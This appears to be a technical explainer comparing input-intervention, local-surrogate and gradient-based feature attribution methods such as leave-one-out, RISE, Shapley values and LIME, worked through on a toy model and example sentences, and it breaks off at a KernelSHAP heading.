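# How input-intervention attribution differs from surrogate and gradient-based attribution

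## What is a feature attribution, and what are the three ways to compute one?

A feature attribution is a list of scores, one for each part of an input, measuring how much each part mattered to one prediction of a machine-learning model. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) gives the example of a model that decides on loan applications, where the parts might be the applicant's job, salary and age. In an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels or patches of pixels, and in a text classifier they are usually words. People want these scores because a neural network computes its output through a long chain of arithmetic on millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from those parameters why an applicant was refused.

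There are three broad ways to compute the scores: changing the input and observing the output, fitting a simple model to the original model's behaviour around the input, or differentiating the output with respect to the input. Each gives one number per feature, so the results look alike even when they measure different things.

### Models, inputs and scores

Let f be a model that takes an input x = (x1, …, xd) with d features and returns a single number f(x). A classifier returns one number per class, so the user picks a class and takes f(x) to be the number for that class. An attribution is a vector φ = (φ1, …, φd), where φi is the score of feature xi. In many methods, the sign of φi shows whether the feature counts towards the prediction or against it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu from a patient's record, where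 "sneeze" and "headache" count towards the prediction and "no fatigue" counts against it.

Whoever computes an attribution has to choose what counts as a feature, and that choice limits what the attribution can show. A text classifier typically works on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words, but a score for the 57th number in an embedding would not help anyone understand a prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore explain text models by the presence or absence of whole words, and image models by the presence or absence of super-pixels, which are contiguous patches of similar pixels. They note that the presence or absence of super-pixels cannot explain why a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is everywhere in the image.

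Attribution is also narrower than explanation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses "attribution" only for splitting one prediction into contributions from features. It treats rules, similar training examples and counterfactuals ("the bank would have approved the loan at a higher salary") as other kinds of explanation.

### Scope, timing and access

In *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP*, Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch (2022) sort explanation methods by several separate properties, partly because older classifications mixed these properties up. One of their examples is the term "saliency method", which usually refers to gradient methods but describes only a set of importance scores over input features. Almost any kind of method can produce such scores.

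Feature attributions, in the sense used here, are *local* explanations, which cover one input or its close surroundings. A *global* explanation covers the model's behaviour over the whole range of data. A feature can matter a great deal for one input and hardly at all across the data, or the other way round. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to sort newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "atheism", with 94% accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, their attribution gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no connection to religion. Because this finding was local, they looked at the training data to learn how far the problem went. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

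*Post hoc* explanations come from an outside method applied to a model after training. *Built-in* explanations come out of the model together with the prediction, as when a review classifier first selects a few phrases and then predicts from those phrases alone. All three families of attribution are post hoc. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn against automatically trusting built-in explanations more, because the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be checked. Their example is attention, the set of weights with which many language models mix information from different words. Researchers had treated these weights as a ready-made explanation until several studies cast doubt on that use.

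The remaining property is how much access to the model a method needs. A *black-box* method sees only inputs and outputs, while a *white-box* method also uses the model's internals. If an image classifier runs behind a web service, anyone can grey out part of a photograph, resubmit it and compare the outputs, but the service gives no derivatives. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, treat access to gradients as a separate level between running the model and knowing every weight and operation. This distinction is useful because some methods need only the derivative of the output, which standard software computes automatically, while others need rules for each layer of the network.

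### Baseline and completeness

Saying that a feature mattered implies a comparison with a case where it is missing. Most models cannot take an input with a missing feature, so a reference input called the *baseline*, written x′, provides a replacement value. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) compare using a baseline to the way people assign blame by imagining that the cause is absent. They suggest a black image as the baseline for object recognition and an embedding of zeros for text.

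Other kinds of data need other baselines. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) used all zeros for handwritten digits, because the background of those images is zero. For DNA sequences, they used either the average frequencies of the four letters or shuffled copies of the sequence. They chose baselines by asking "what am I interested in measuring differences against?"

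The choice of baseline can change the scores. Sarpong and Commey use the model f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Compared with the baseline (0, 0), both features have changed and the output has risen from 0 to 1, and two standard methods give each feature 1/2. Compared with the baseline (1, 0), only x2 has changed, so x2 gets 1 and x1 gets 0. Both results are correct because the two baselines set up different comparisons.

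*Completeness* is the property that the scores add up to the difference between the output at the input and the output at the baseline:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

Madsen and colleagues use an illustrative classifier that gives the phrase "the year's best and most unpredictable comedy" a 0.91 probability of being positive. If it gives the baseline 0.50, a complete attribution distributes exactly 0.41 over the words, and a score of 0.20 for "best" means that the word accounts for about half of the rise. This is what *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) means when it says that completeness grounds the magnitude and sign of the scores. Without completeness, the scores may support little more than a ranking of features. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the property most valuable when the model's output is used as a number,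 such as an insurance premium, rather than only to pick the top class.

Completeness is a weak constraint all the same. An attribution that gave the whole 0.41 to the word "the" would satisfy it.

### Faithfulness

Giving everything to "the" is presumably wrong because the model did not work that way. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. Jacovi and Goldberg separate it from *plausibility*, which is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and they invent a system to show how much the two can differ. The system highlights random content words in a text when the model's answer is right, and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users will tend to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, which are the correct ones, so they do better at their task with the system than without it, even though the highlights have nothing to do with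 how the model reached any of its answers.

In the worst case they consider, a judge reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation of it. They conclude that human judgement should play no part in testing faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out, and a critic who looks long enough will find an input where the omission matters. Researchers still have no agreed way to measure the degree, as Lyu and colleagues note, and this complicates every comparison between the families of methods.

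### Two senses of "rationale"

Researchers who study text models often call attributions *rationales*. A rationale is a part of the input offered as the reason for a prediction. The word has two uses, which differ in where that part comes from.

In the older use the model selects the rationale itself. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, trained two networks together on beer reviews. A generator marks each word of the review as selected (z_t = 1) or not (z_t = 0), and an encoder predicts the rating from the selected words only. For a review with five stars for appearance, the rationale might be "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Training minimises the expected value of

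$$\|\mathrm{enc}(z, x) - y\|^2 + \lambda_1 \|z\| + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|$$

where y is the true rating. The first term makes the selected words sufficient for a good prediction, the second keeps the selection short, and the third favours unbroken phrases over scattered words. For appearance, the best version selected 14% of the words, and 96% of those lay in sentences that annotators had marked as being about appearance; the figure for an attention-based model was 81%. By the standard of Jacovi and Goldberg this is evidence of plausibility, because it measures agreement with people.

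In the newer use, a method first scores every word, and the rationale is the set of words with the highest scores. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark for rationales, calls the two approaches "hard" and "soft" selection. To compare them, it turns soft scores into a rationale by keeping the top k words, where k is the average length of the rationales that human annotators marked in the same dataset.

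Reducing scores to a selection of words loses information. In another illustrative example from Madsen and colleagues, their classifier wrongly calls the phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" positive, with a probability of 0.82. The scores for "positive" might be 0.42 for "handsome", 0.03 for "but", −0.20 for "unfulfilling", 0.05 for "suspense" and 0.10 for "drama". The top two words would then be "handsome" and "drama", and the two-word span with the highest total would be "handsome but". Neither selection includes "unfulfilling", the only word that pushed the prediction toward the correct label.

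With hard selection, words outside the rationale cannot have influenced the predicting network because it never receives them, but the selection doesn't show how much each chosen word mattered. When the rationale is instead the top-scored words, the other words may also have influenced the prediction, because the model received the whole text.

Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, combine the two. They train a first model on full texts, score the words by any method, extract the top-scored words or the best span, and train a second classifier that sees only these snippets. The snippets faithfully represent what the second classifier was given, but the method does not require them to be faithful to the first model.

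### The three families

The definitions below are based on what a person does to the model, and the misclassified phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" can illustrate all of them.

**Input intervention** means removing or replacing features of the input, rerunning the unchanged model and measuring the change in output. For example, suppose a classifier's positive score falls from 0.82 to 0.40 when "handsome" is deleted from "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama". The word then gets a score of 0.42. Removing one feature at a time is called *leave-one-out*, or *occlusion* when the features are regions of an image. Shrikumar and colleagues trace the approach to work that covered up segments of images and to genomics work that introduced virtual mutations at single positions in a DNA sequence. It needs only black-box access to the model, but requires one run for every altered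 input.

A **local surrogate** is a simple model, usually linear, fitted to the original model's outputs near one input. To build one for the phrase, one would create many versions with random words missing, record the classifier's output for each, and find the weights, one per word, that best reproduce those outputs when added up. These weights are the attribution. LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, works this way and gives more influence to versions closer to the original. The distribution of altered inputs is the *neighbourhood*, and the attribution describes the model over that neighbourhood. This method also needs only black-box access. It can use the same queries as an input intervention, but it then fits a model to the outputs.

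A **gradient attribution** is computed from derivatives of the output with respect to the input features. According to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), gradients quantify the effect of "infinitesimal changes in input features". The word "handsome" stays in the input, and the derivative measures how fast the positive score would change if the numbers representing the word shifted very slightly. Some methods then multiply or average such derivatives. This approach requires access to gradients, and *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* restricts it to differentiable models with continuous inputs. Words are not continuous, so for text these methods differentiate with respect to the embeddings and combine the results into one score per word. A random forest has no useful derivative because its output moves in steps, but the other two families can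 handle it.

A gradient and an intervention both measure how the output responds to a change in the input, but the change is tiny for a gradient and large for an intervention. The two results differ only in scale when the model is linear, but they can differ greatly when it is nonlinear.

Not all published surveys divide the methods this way. *GECOBench* (2024), a benchmark for bias in explanations, has two groups, gradient-based methods and "local sampling or surrogate approaches", while *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* has four. One of those four contains methods that pass relevance backwards through the network using a *propagation rule* other than the ordinary derivative.

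### A toy model

A small function makes it possible to compare the families by hand:

$$f(x) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2) + \min(1,\; 2x_3)$$

The input is (1, 1, 1) and the baseline is (0, 0, 0).

The first term adds x1 and x2 and caps the sum at 1. Either feature alone is enough to reach the cap, so the two are interchangeable. A sentiment classifier would behave like this if "superb" or "excellent" raised its score by the same amount whether one or both appeared. The term is based on a small network that Shrikumar and colleagues used to show how attribution methods can go wrong.

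The second term depends only on x3. It rises from 0 to 1 as x3 goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays flat. At x3 = 1, small changes in x3 no longer change the output, even though x3 matters. This is called *saturation*. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. That function equals min(1, x), and they compare x = 2 with a baseline of 0. The second term here replaces x with 2·x3, so their x = 2 corresponds to x3 = 1.

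At the input, both sums inside the brackets equal 2 and both terms are capped at 1, so f(1,1,1) = 1 + 1 = 2. At the baseline, f(0,0,0) = 0. A complete attribution must therefore distribute a total of 2 across the three features. Since the terms share no features, x3 accounts for 1, and x1 and x2 together account for the other 1. The formula does not determine how to split that 1 between x1 and x2.

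## How does attribution by input intervention work?

*Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks* (Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols, 2021) traces research on input interventions in neural networks back to a study by Zeiler and Fergus, who covered parts of photographs with plain grey masks.

Attribution by input intervention requires four choices: the features (say, patches of 20 by 20 pixels), what to replace a removed feature with (grey), which output to measure (the probability of "dog"), and how to turn changes in that output into one score per patch (the drop when the patch turns grey). Different choices can produce different scores for the same model and photograph.

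### Leave-one-out

The simplest way to get a score is to remove each feature in turn and put it back before removing the next:

$$\phi_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here x∖i is the input with feature i replaced by its baseline value. A positive score means that the replacement lowered the output. The method needs d + 1 runs, one on the full input and one for each of the d features.

For a model that writes text, f is often the log probability of the model's original response. *AttriBoT* (2024) uses this f to find which passages in a long prompt a response depended on. Scoring 50 passages takes 51 runs of the model, and according to the paper, scoring very long prompts can take orders of magnitude more compute than writing the response.

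Negative scores, where erasing something improves the model's decision, are useful too. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) erases words, phrases, individual numbers in word embeddings, and hidden units. It uses negative scores for error analysis, since they point to things the model relied on but should have ignored.

Leave-one-out can give a score of 0 to inputs that affect the output. One example is the toy model f(x) = min(1, x1 + x2) + min(1, 2x3), with input (1, 1, 1) and baseline (0, 0, 0), where the full output is 2. Setting x1 to 0 leaves the output at 2, because x2 keeps the first term at min(1, 0 + 1) = 1. The same happens when x2 is set to 0 and x1 is kept. Setting x3 to 0 removes the second term and lowers the output to 1. The scores are therefore (0, 0, 1), even though setting x1 and x2 to 0 together also lowers the output from 2 to 1.

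Leave-one-out misses redundant features because it tests each feature only while all the others are present. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", both words might get a score of zero because removing either one leaves the other in place.

Leave-one-out undercounts features that can replace each other, but it overcounts features that have an effect only together. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) gives the example of two features that raise the output from 0 to 1 only when both are present. Removing either one loses the whole effect, so each gets a score of 1, and the scores add up to 2 even though the total effect is 1. To tell interchangeable features from ones that work only together, one has to remove features in groups.

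### Removing features in groups

*RISE* (2018), a method for image classifiers, removes groups at random. It generates many masks that each hide a random part of the image, runs the classifier on every masked image, and gives each pixel the average output over the masks that left it visible:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot M) \mid M_i = 1\right]$$

M is a random mask of zeros and ones, and x ⊙ M is the image with the masked pixels set to zero. In practice, the masks start as coarse grids that hide each cell with probability 0.5, and the method enlarges and shifts them to fit the image.

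On the toy model, when x1 is visible, the first term equals 1 and the second equals 1 half of the time, so x1 scores 1.5. By symmetry, x2 also scores 1.5. When x3 is visible, the second term equals 1, and the first equals 1 unless the mask hides both x1 and x2, which happens a quarter of the time, so x3 scores 1.75. The baseline for these scores is 1.25, the average output over all masks, which is what a fourth feature with no effect would score. All three features score above this baseline, so random masking has detected x1 and x2, but its scores do not add up to the output.

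Other methods return a set of features. Some look for the smallest set whose removal changes the model's decision. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* does this for text, using reinforcement learning to search for the fewest words to erase. Others look for the smallest set that preserves the decision when all other features are removed. Suppose the toy model approves a loan when its output is above 1.5. Removing x3 alone turns the approval into a refusal, so the first kind of search returns {x3} and omits x1 and x2. Preserving the approval requires x3 and either x1 or x2, so the second kind has two equally good answers, {x1, x3} and {x2, x3}. A user who sees only {x1, x3} would wrongly conclude that x2 was irrelevant.

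Vafa, Blei and colleagues (2021), in *Rationales for Sequential Predictions*, search for preserving sets in language models. For example, in the sentence "The Supreme Court on Tuesday rejected a challenge to the constitutionality of the ...", GPT-2 needed only "Supreme", "Court", "challenge" and "the" to predict "constitutionality". Finding the smallest set is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it quickly in all cases, so they build the set greedily. The search starts with no words, repeatedly adds the word that most increases the probability of the target, and stops once the target is the model's top prediction. In their illustration, the set already contains "dogs" and the target is "bark". Adding "loud" gives "bark" a probability of 0.41, compared with 0.13 for "hungry" and 0.03 for "and", so the search adds "loud".

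Anchors, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published in 2018 as a successor to LIME, is less strict about preservation. An anchor is a set of features A such that the decision almost always stays the same when A is fixed and the rest of the input varies:

$$P\left(\text{decision}(z) = \text{decision}(x) \mid z \text{ contains } A\right) \geq \tau$$

The threshold τ might be 0.95, and z is an altered input drawn at random. If each free feature of the toy model is equally likely to be on or off in these draws, {x3} preserves the loan approval only 75% of the time, so it is not an anchor. {x1, x3} preserves it every time. Among the sets that pass, the search selects the one that applies to the most inputs.

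An intervention can also replace a word instead of deleting it. Deleting "unfulfilling" from "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" tests what the classifier does without the word, while changing it to "satisfying" tests what it does with the opposite claim. These replacements are *counterfactual* edits, usually made to find a small change that flips the prediction. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) describes two systems that generate them. CREST masks some words and then rewrites them, and Polyjuice produces varied, realistic rewrites of a whole sentence. The edited text is still a normal sentence, but the edit's effect on the prediction depends on the new word as much as on the old one.

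### The Shapley value

Leave-one-out tests each feature with all the others present. One could instead add each feature alone to the baseline, but on the toy model this gives (1, 1, 1), which counts the first term twice. The *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, averages over these two situations and everything in between. Let F(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present and the others are at their baseline. Then

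$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq D \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[F(S \cup \{i\}) - F(S)\right]$$

where D is the set of all d features. Each bracket is the result of one intervention, adding feature i to the set S. The fraction in front is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

For x1 in the toy model, S can be four different sets:

| Features already present | Weight | Change when x1 is added |
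|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1 |
| x2 | 1/6 | 0 |
| x3 | 1/6 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/3 | 0 |

The weighted sum is 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for x2. Adding x3 always raises the output by 1, whichever other features are already present, so x3 gets 1. The Shapley values (0.5, 0.5, 1) add up to 2, the difference between the output at the input and at the baseline.

Shapley values satisfy completeness for every model, a property game theorists call *efficiency*. They also give equal scores to features that always have equal effects (symmetry) and a score of zero to a feature that never has an effect (the null player property). When a model is the sum of two functions, each feature's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values for those functions (additivity). No other way of splitting the output has all four properties.

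One number per feature still cannot show how features interact. The linear model 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + x3 has the same Shapley values as the toy model at the same input, but its first two features each add 0.5 and neither can replace the other. The difference appears only in the separate interventions that the Shapley value averages over. Removing x1 alone lowers the linear model's output by 0.5 but does not change the toy model's output.

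The main obstacle is the amount of computation. An exact calculation needs F(S) for every set of features, and d features form 2^d sets. The toy model has 8 sets, a 20-word sentence has 1,048,576, and a 30-word sentence has over a billion.

Sampling reduces this to something manageable. One draws a random order of the features, starts from the baseline, adds the features one at a time and records how much the output changes at each step. A single order provides one measurement for every feature, and the estimate is the average over m orders:

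$$\hat{\phi}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left[F(S_j^{(i)} \cup \{i\}) - F(S_j^{(i)})\right]$$

where S_j^(i) is the set of features that come before i in the j-th order. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) uses this formula with 64 orders to divide value among sources of training data, but the arithmetic is the same for words. For 20 words, 64 orders take at most 1,218 runs. The changes within each order add up to the full difference, so the estimates are complete however few orders one draws. What suffers is the split between features. In the toy model, x1 adds 1 in half of the orders and 0 in the others, so with 64 orders its estimated score of 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.06.

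For decision trees, the TreeSHAP algorithm uses the structure of the tree to compute Shapley values in polynomial time. Another shortcut is to estimate the values by fitting a regression, but this approach belongs with the surrogate methods.

### The removal framework

*Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes occlusion, RISE and the Shapley value with the same three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it observes, and how it summarises each feature's influence. The paper fits 26 existing methods into this scheme. The longer journal version, *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), also covers 26 existing methods and adds more than 60 new ones, made by recombining the choices.

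The table below shows some of the combinations. Meaningful Perturbations and FIDO-CA are methods for images, and SHAP is the best-known method based on Shapley values. A permutation test shuffles one column of a dataset to measure how much worse the model performs.

| Method | Removal | Behaviour | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | set to zero | one prediction | effect of removing one feature |
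| RISE | set to zero | one prediction | average output when present |
| Meaningful Perturbations | blur | one prediction | small set whose removal lowers the output |
| FIDO-CA | fill in with a generative model | one prediction | small set that keeps the output high |
| SHAP | average over values from the data | one prediction | Shapley value |
| Permutation test | average over values from the data | error over the whole dataset | effect of removing one feature |

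Covert and colleagues make the first choice precise by defining a *subset function* F(x, S). Its output must not depend on the values of features outside S, and it must equal the original model's output when S contains every feature. Setting features to zero satisfies both conditions, but blurring violates the first because a blurred region still depends on the original pixels.

The second choice can reverse the sign of a score. Suppose again that deleting "handsome" from the misclassified phrase lowers the positive probability from 0.82 to 0.40. If the observed behaviour is the positive probability, "handsome" scores +0.42. If it is the log probability of the true label, "negative", the word scores ln 0.18 − ln 0.60, or about −1.20. Both scores are correct, because the word raised the positive probability and so made the prediction worse.

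The framework covers more than input interventions. It includes LIME, which fits a surrogate, and some methods that train a separate model for each set of features. Retraining is not an input intervention, because the new output comes from a different model than the one being explained. The framework is most useful for showing that the choices are independent. For example, someone who likes Shapley values but distrusts grey patches can still use Shapley values and remove features in another way.

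### Are altered inputs a fair test?

A photograph with a grey square in it, or a sentence with half its words missing, may be unlike anything in the training data. The model's output on such an off-distribution input may change because the input is strange, rather than because it lacks the removed information. In that case, the score reflects how the model handles damaged inputs instead of how much it relies on the removed information.

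Vafa and colleagues show that this happens. They gave GPT-2 contexts in which the only visible word was "the", placed somewhere other than the first position. Its top prediction for the next word was "the" again. They also trained two small models on strings of 17 random bits followed by an equals sign and the majority bit. The models did equally well on complete strings. When most of the bits were hidden, the majority was uncertain, but the predictions of the model with ordinary training did not reflect this. GPT-2 dates from 2019, and the effect may be larger or smaller in newer models. In *Noiser*, Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues (2025) still treat it as a central difficulty for text. They argue that masking a small area of an image usually preserves its meaning, whereas changing a single word can push a text out of distribution.

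Researchers have proposed several replies, and each has a cost.

Blurring avoids sharp artificial edges and takes little compute. But it removes only fine detail, so a large, smooth object such as a mountain remains recognizable, and the method may then underestimate the mountain's importance.

**Sampling** replaces the missing features with values from real data and averages the model's outputs. Each value is realistic by itself, but the combination may not be, as when one loan applicant's salary is paired with another applicant's job. Drawing only values that fit the remaining features would avoid this, but the distributions of those values are hard to estimate, and the choice between the two ways of drawing also affects what the scores mean causally. Sampling also multiplies the number of model runs, so 100 draws for each set of features would turn the 1,218 runs for a 20-word sentence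 into about 120,000.

**Infilling** uses a second model to fill the gap with plausible text or pixels. FIDO-CA does this for images and gets good results from a single sample. The altered inputs look natural, but the scores also depend on the second model. If that model can predict the missing part from the context, it may restore the information the intervention was meant to remove, giving an important feature a low score.

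**Training with masks** is the only one of these replies that teaches the model what a missing word means. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts with randomly dropped words, after which it stopped repeating "the" and did as well as before on complete texts. However, this method requires access to the weights and further training, and the resulting explanation describes the fine-tuned model. The original model may have used different words to make the same predictions, even if both models are equally accurate.

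Noiser disturbs words without removing them. It adds random noise to one word's embedding and uses a binary search to find the largest amount of noise that leaves the model's prediction unchanged. After doing this for every word, it takes the smallest of these amounts, applies it to each word in turn, and scores the word by how much the probability of the original prediction falls. This keeps the inputs closer to the model's training data than removing words would. But the method needs access to the embeddings, and it measures sensitivity to a small disturbance, which is closer to what a gradient measures than to the effect of removing the word.

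### Language models behind an interface

Many of the most capable language models are available only through a company's interface, which rules out fine-tuning and adding noise to embeddings. *ICX360* (Wei, Luss and colleagues, 2025), a software toolkit for explaining language models, distinguishes interfaces that return only text from those that also return probabilities for the output words. One can use the leave-one-out formula directly with probabilities, but not with text alone, because then there is no number f(x) to subtract from.

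*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes MExGen, a method in ICX360 that compares responses using a *scalarizer*, a function that turns text into a number. MExGen removes a piece of the prompt, collects the new response and measures how similar it is to the original. The measure can be, for example, the cosine similarity between embeddings of the two responses, or the odds that one response implies the other according to a separate language model. A piece scores highly if the response changes a lot without it. The scores therefore depend on the chosen measure of similarity, and a large change does not show whether the new response is better or worse.

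MExGen limits the number of queries by scoring whole sentences first and then splitting only the most important ones into phrases or words. With leave-one-out, a 40-sentence document needs 40 altered prompts at the first stage, while removing one word at a time might need 800. MExGen can also use a local form of the Shapley value that removes only sentences near the one it is scoring, which keeps the number of queries proportional to the number of sentences.

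ICX360 also includes a counterfactual method, CELL, which uses an infilling model to replace a few words of the prompt. It uses a limited number of queries to search for a small edit that changes the response in a chosen way, such as making it contradict the original response.

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt, which causes a further problem. Naudot and colleagues analyze how this affects Shapley values. Completeness holds because the output for each intermediate set of features appears in the sum once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the two cancel. If the program queries the model again each time, the two outputs may differ, and the difference ends up in the scores. Storing the first answer for each set and reusing it restores completeness, but it also hides the randomness from the user, who may think the model is more consistent than it is.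 Averaging several answers per set makes the scores more stable but does not guarantee that they add up exactly.

One experiment applied this method to gpt-4.1-mini through OpenAI's API. Each prompt listed a patient's symptoms and asked for the most likely disease. The symptoms were the features, and the score depended on how similar the new answer was to the original. For 10 symptoms, the plain Shapley formula takes 10,240 queries, and storing answers for reuse reduces this to 1,024. A *sliding window*, which computes Shapley values within groups of three neighbouring symptoms while keeping all the others present, needs at most 64. Leave-one-out needs 11. As the number of symptoms varied, the stored-answer version stayed closest to the plain Shapley values, leave-one-out fluctuated most, and the sliding window fell in between. The experiment used a single model and was meant as an illustration.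 Each query costs more with models that reason at length before answering.

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, try to avoid the queries altogether. They collect prompts and responses from the target model and train a second model to recognise which prompts and responses belong together. They then use it to train a small *interpreter* network that picks out the prompt sentences most relevant to a given sentence of the response. Masked prompts cause a distribution shift here too, and an optional step corrects for it by sending some of them to the target model and retraining on the new responses. After training, an explanation takes one pass through the interpreter and no queries to the target model. The interpreter relies on patterns from earlier prompts instead of removing anything from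 the prompt being explained, and Rezaee and colleagues describe its results as observational, not causal. Intervening on the most important sentences would check the results with only a few queries.

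## How does attribution by a local surrogate model work?

RISE averages a model's outputs over many random masks, while a local surrogate method fits a simple model to those outputs. The best-known method of this kind is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). More than 21,000 papers had cited it by January 2025, according to *Which LIME should I trust?*, a survey of its many variants (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025).

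### LIME step by step

The misclassified phrase "handsome but unfulfilling suspense drama" can serve as the input.

1. Choose features that a person can understand, here the five words. A *mask* z′ of ones and zeros records which words are present, so (1, 0, 0, 1, 1) stands for "handsome suspense drama".
2. Draw many random masks. Ribeiro and colleagues first draw how many words to keep and then which ones.
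3. Turn each mask back into an altered input z and run the classifier on it to get f(z).
4. Give each altered input a weight π_x(z) that shrinks as the input gets further from the original. The usual choice is exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²), where D is a distance and σ, the *kernel width*, sets how quickly the weight falls.
5. Fit a linear model g to the outputs, with one coefficient per word.
6. Read off the coefficients as the scores.

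Ribeiro and colleagues write all this as a single minimisation:

$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\left(f(z) - g(z')\right)^2$$

G is the class of simple models from which the surrogate is chosen. The loss term L penalises the surrogate for disagreeing with the original model, weighting disagreements close to x most heavily. The complexity term Ω penalises surrogates that are too complicated to read. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the explanation to K words by setting Ω to zero for up to K words and to infinity beyond that. Finding the best K words exactly is intractable, so they select K words with the Lasso, a regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then refit those K by weighted least squares.

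Running the model takes almost all of the computing time. In 2016, with 5,000 altered inputs, explaining one prediction took under 3 seconds for a random forest on a laptop and about 10 minutes for the Inception image network.

### Fitting the toy model

When each feature of the toy model is either present or at its baseline, the output is z1 + z2 − z1z2 + z3. The formula subtracts z1z2 because x1 and x2 together add no more than either one alone. A linear surrogate has no product term, so it has to divide this effect between the two features.

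Suppose each feature is present independently with probability p, and every altered input has the same weight. The product can be rewritten as

$$z_1 z_2 = p z_1 + p z_2 - p^2 + (z_1 - p)(z_2 - p)$$

The last term averages to zero and is uncorrelated with each of the three features, so least squares leaves it out as error. The fitted surrogate is

$$g(z) = p^2 + (1-p)z_1 + (1-p)z_2 + z_3$$

and the scores are (1 − p, 1 − p, 1). At p = 0.5 they are (0.5, 0.5, 1), and at p = 0.9 they are (0.1, 0.1, 1).

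The scores differ because adding x1 raises the output only when x2 is absent, which happens with probability 1 − p. Adding x1 therefore raises the output 10% of the time if the altered inputs keep 90% of the features, and half of the time if they keep half. As p approaches 1, the scores approach the leave-one-out result of (0, 0, 1). Each set of scores correctly describes the model over a different neighbourhood, so a LIME score means little without knowing how the altered inputs were drawn and weighted.

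| Features present | Model | Surrogate at p = 0.5 | Surrogate at p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| x1 or x2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| x3 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.81 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.01 |
| x3 and one of x1, x2 | 2 | 1.75 | 1.91 |
| all | 2 | 2.25 | 2.01 |

### What the fit adds to the queries

An input intervention measures the model's output on altered inputs, and a surrogate also predicts the output for altered inputs that were never run. A linear surrogate fitted to 1,000 masks of a 20-word sentence implicitly predicts the output for the other million or so, on the assumption that each word adds about the same amount whichever other words are present. Under this smoothing assumption, every output carries information about every word, which is why the surrogate can use so few queries. The assumption fails when features interact, as x1 and x2 do.

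We can measure how closely the surrogate's predictions match the model's output, commonly with R², the share of the variation in that output that the surrogate reproduces. For the toy model, R² is 0.86 at p = 0.5 and 0.92 at p = 0.9. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest showing users an estimate of this kind. I think this is useful but rarely enough, because a good fit shows only that the surrogate is accurate within its own neighbourhood. The surrogate at p = 0.9 has the better fit, yet it predicts 0.81 for the empty input, where the model returns 0.

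Fitting a surrogate also requires choosing its model class. Ribeiro and colleagues used linear models but allow for decision trees and rule lists. LORE, which Riccardo Guidotti and colleagues published in 2018, fits a small decision tree to altered inputs generated by a genetic algorithm. The tree gives a rule for the decision and others for changes that would reverse it. If the toy model approves loans above an output of 1.5, a tree could give the rule "x3 and x1 are present, so approve" and the reversal "without x3, refuse". Such rules can express interactions, but they don't give each feature a score, and the rules in this example leave out x2.

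Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME finds the features a model uses by training logistic regressions and decision trees on book and DVD reviews, with each model using at most ten words per prediction. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words on average. Greedily removing one word at a time did much worse on the trees, where changing a single word often had no effect on the prediction. The test favoured LIME because the models used no more words than its explanations could include.

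### KernelSHAP

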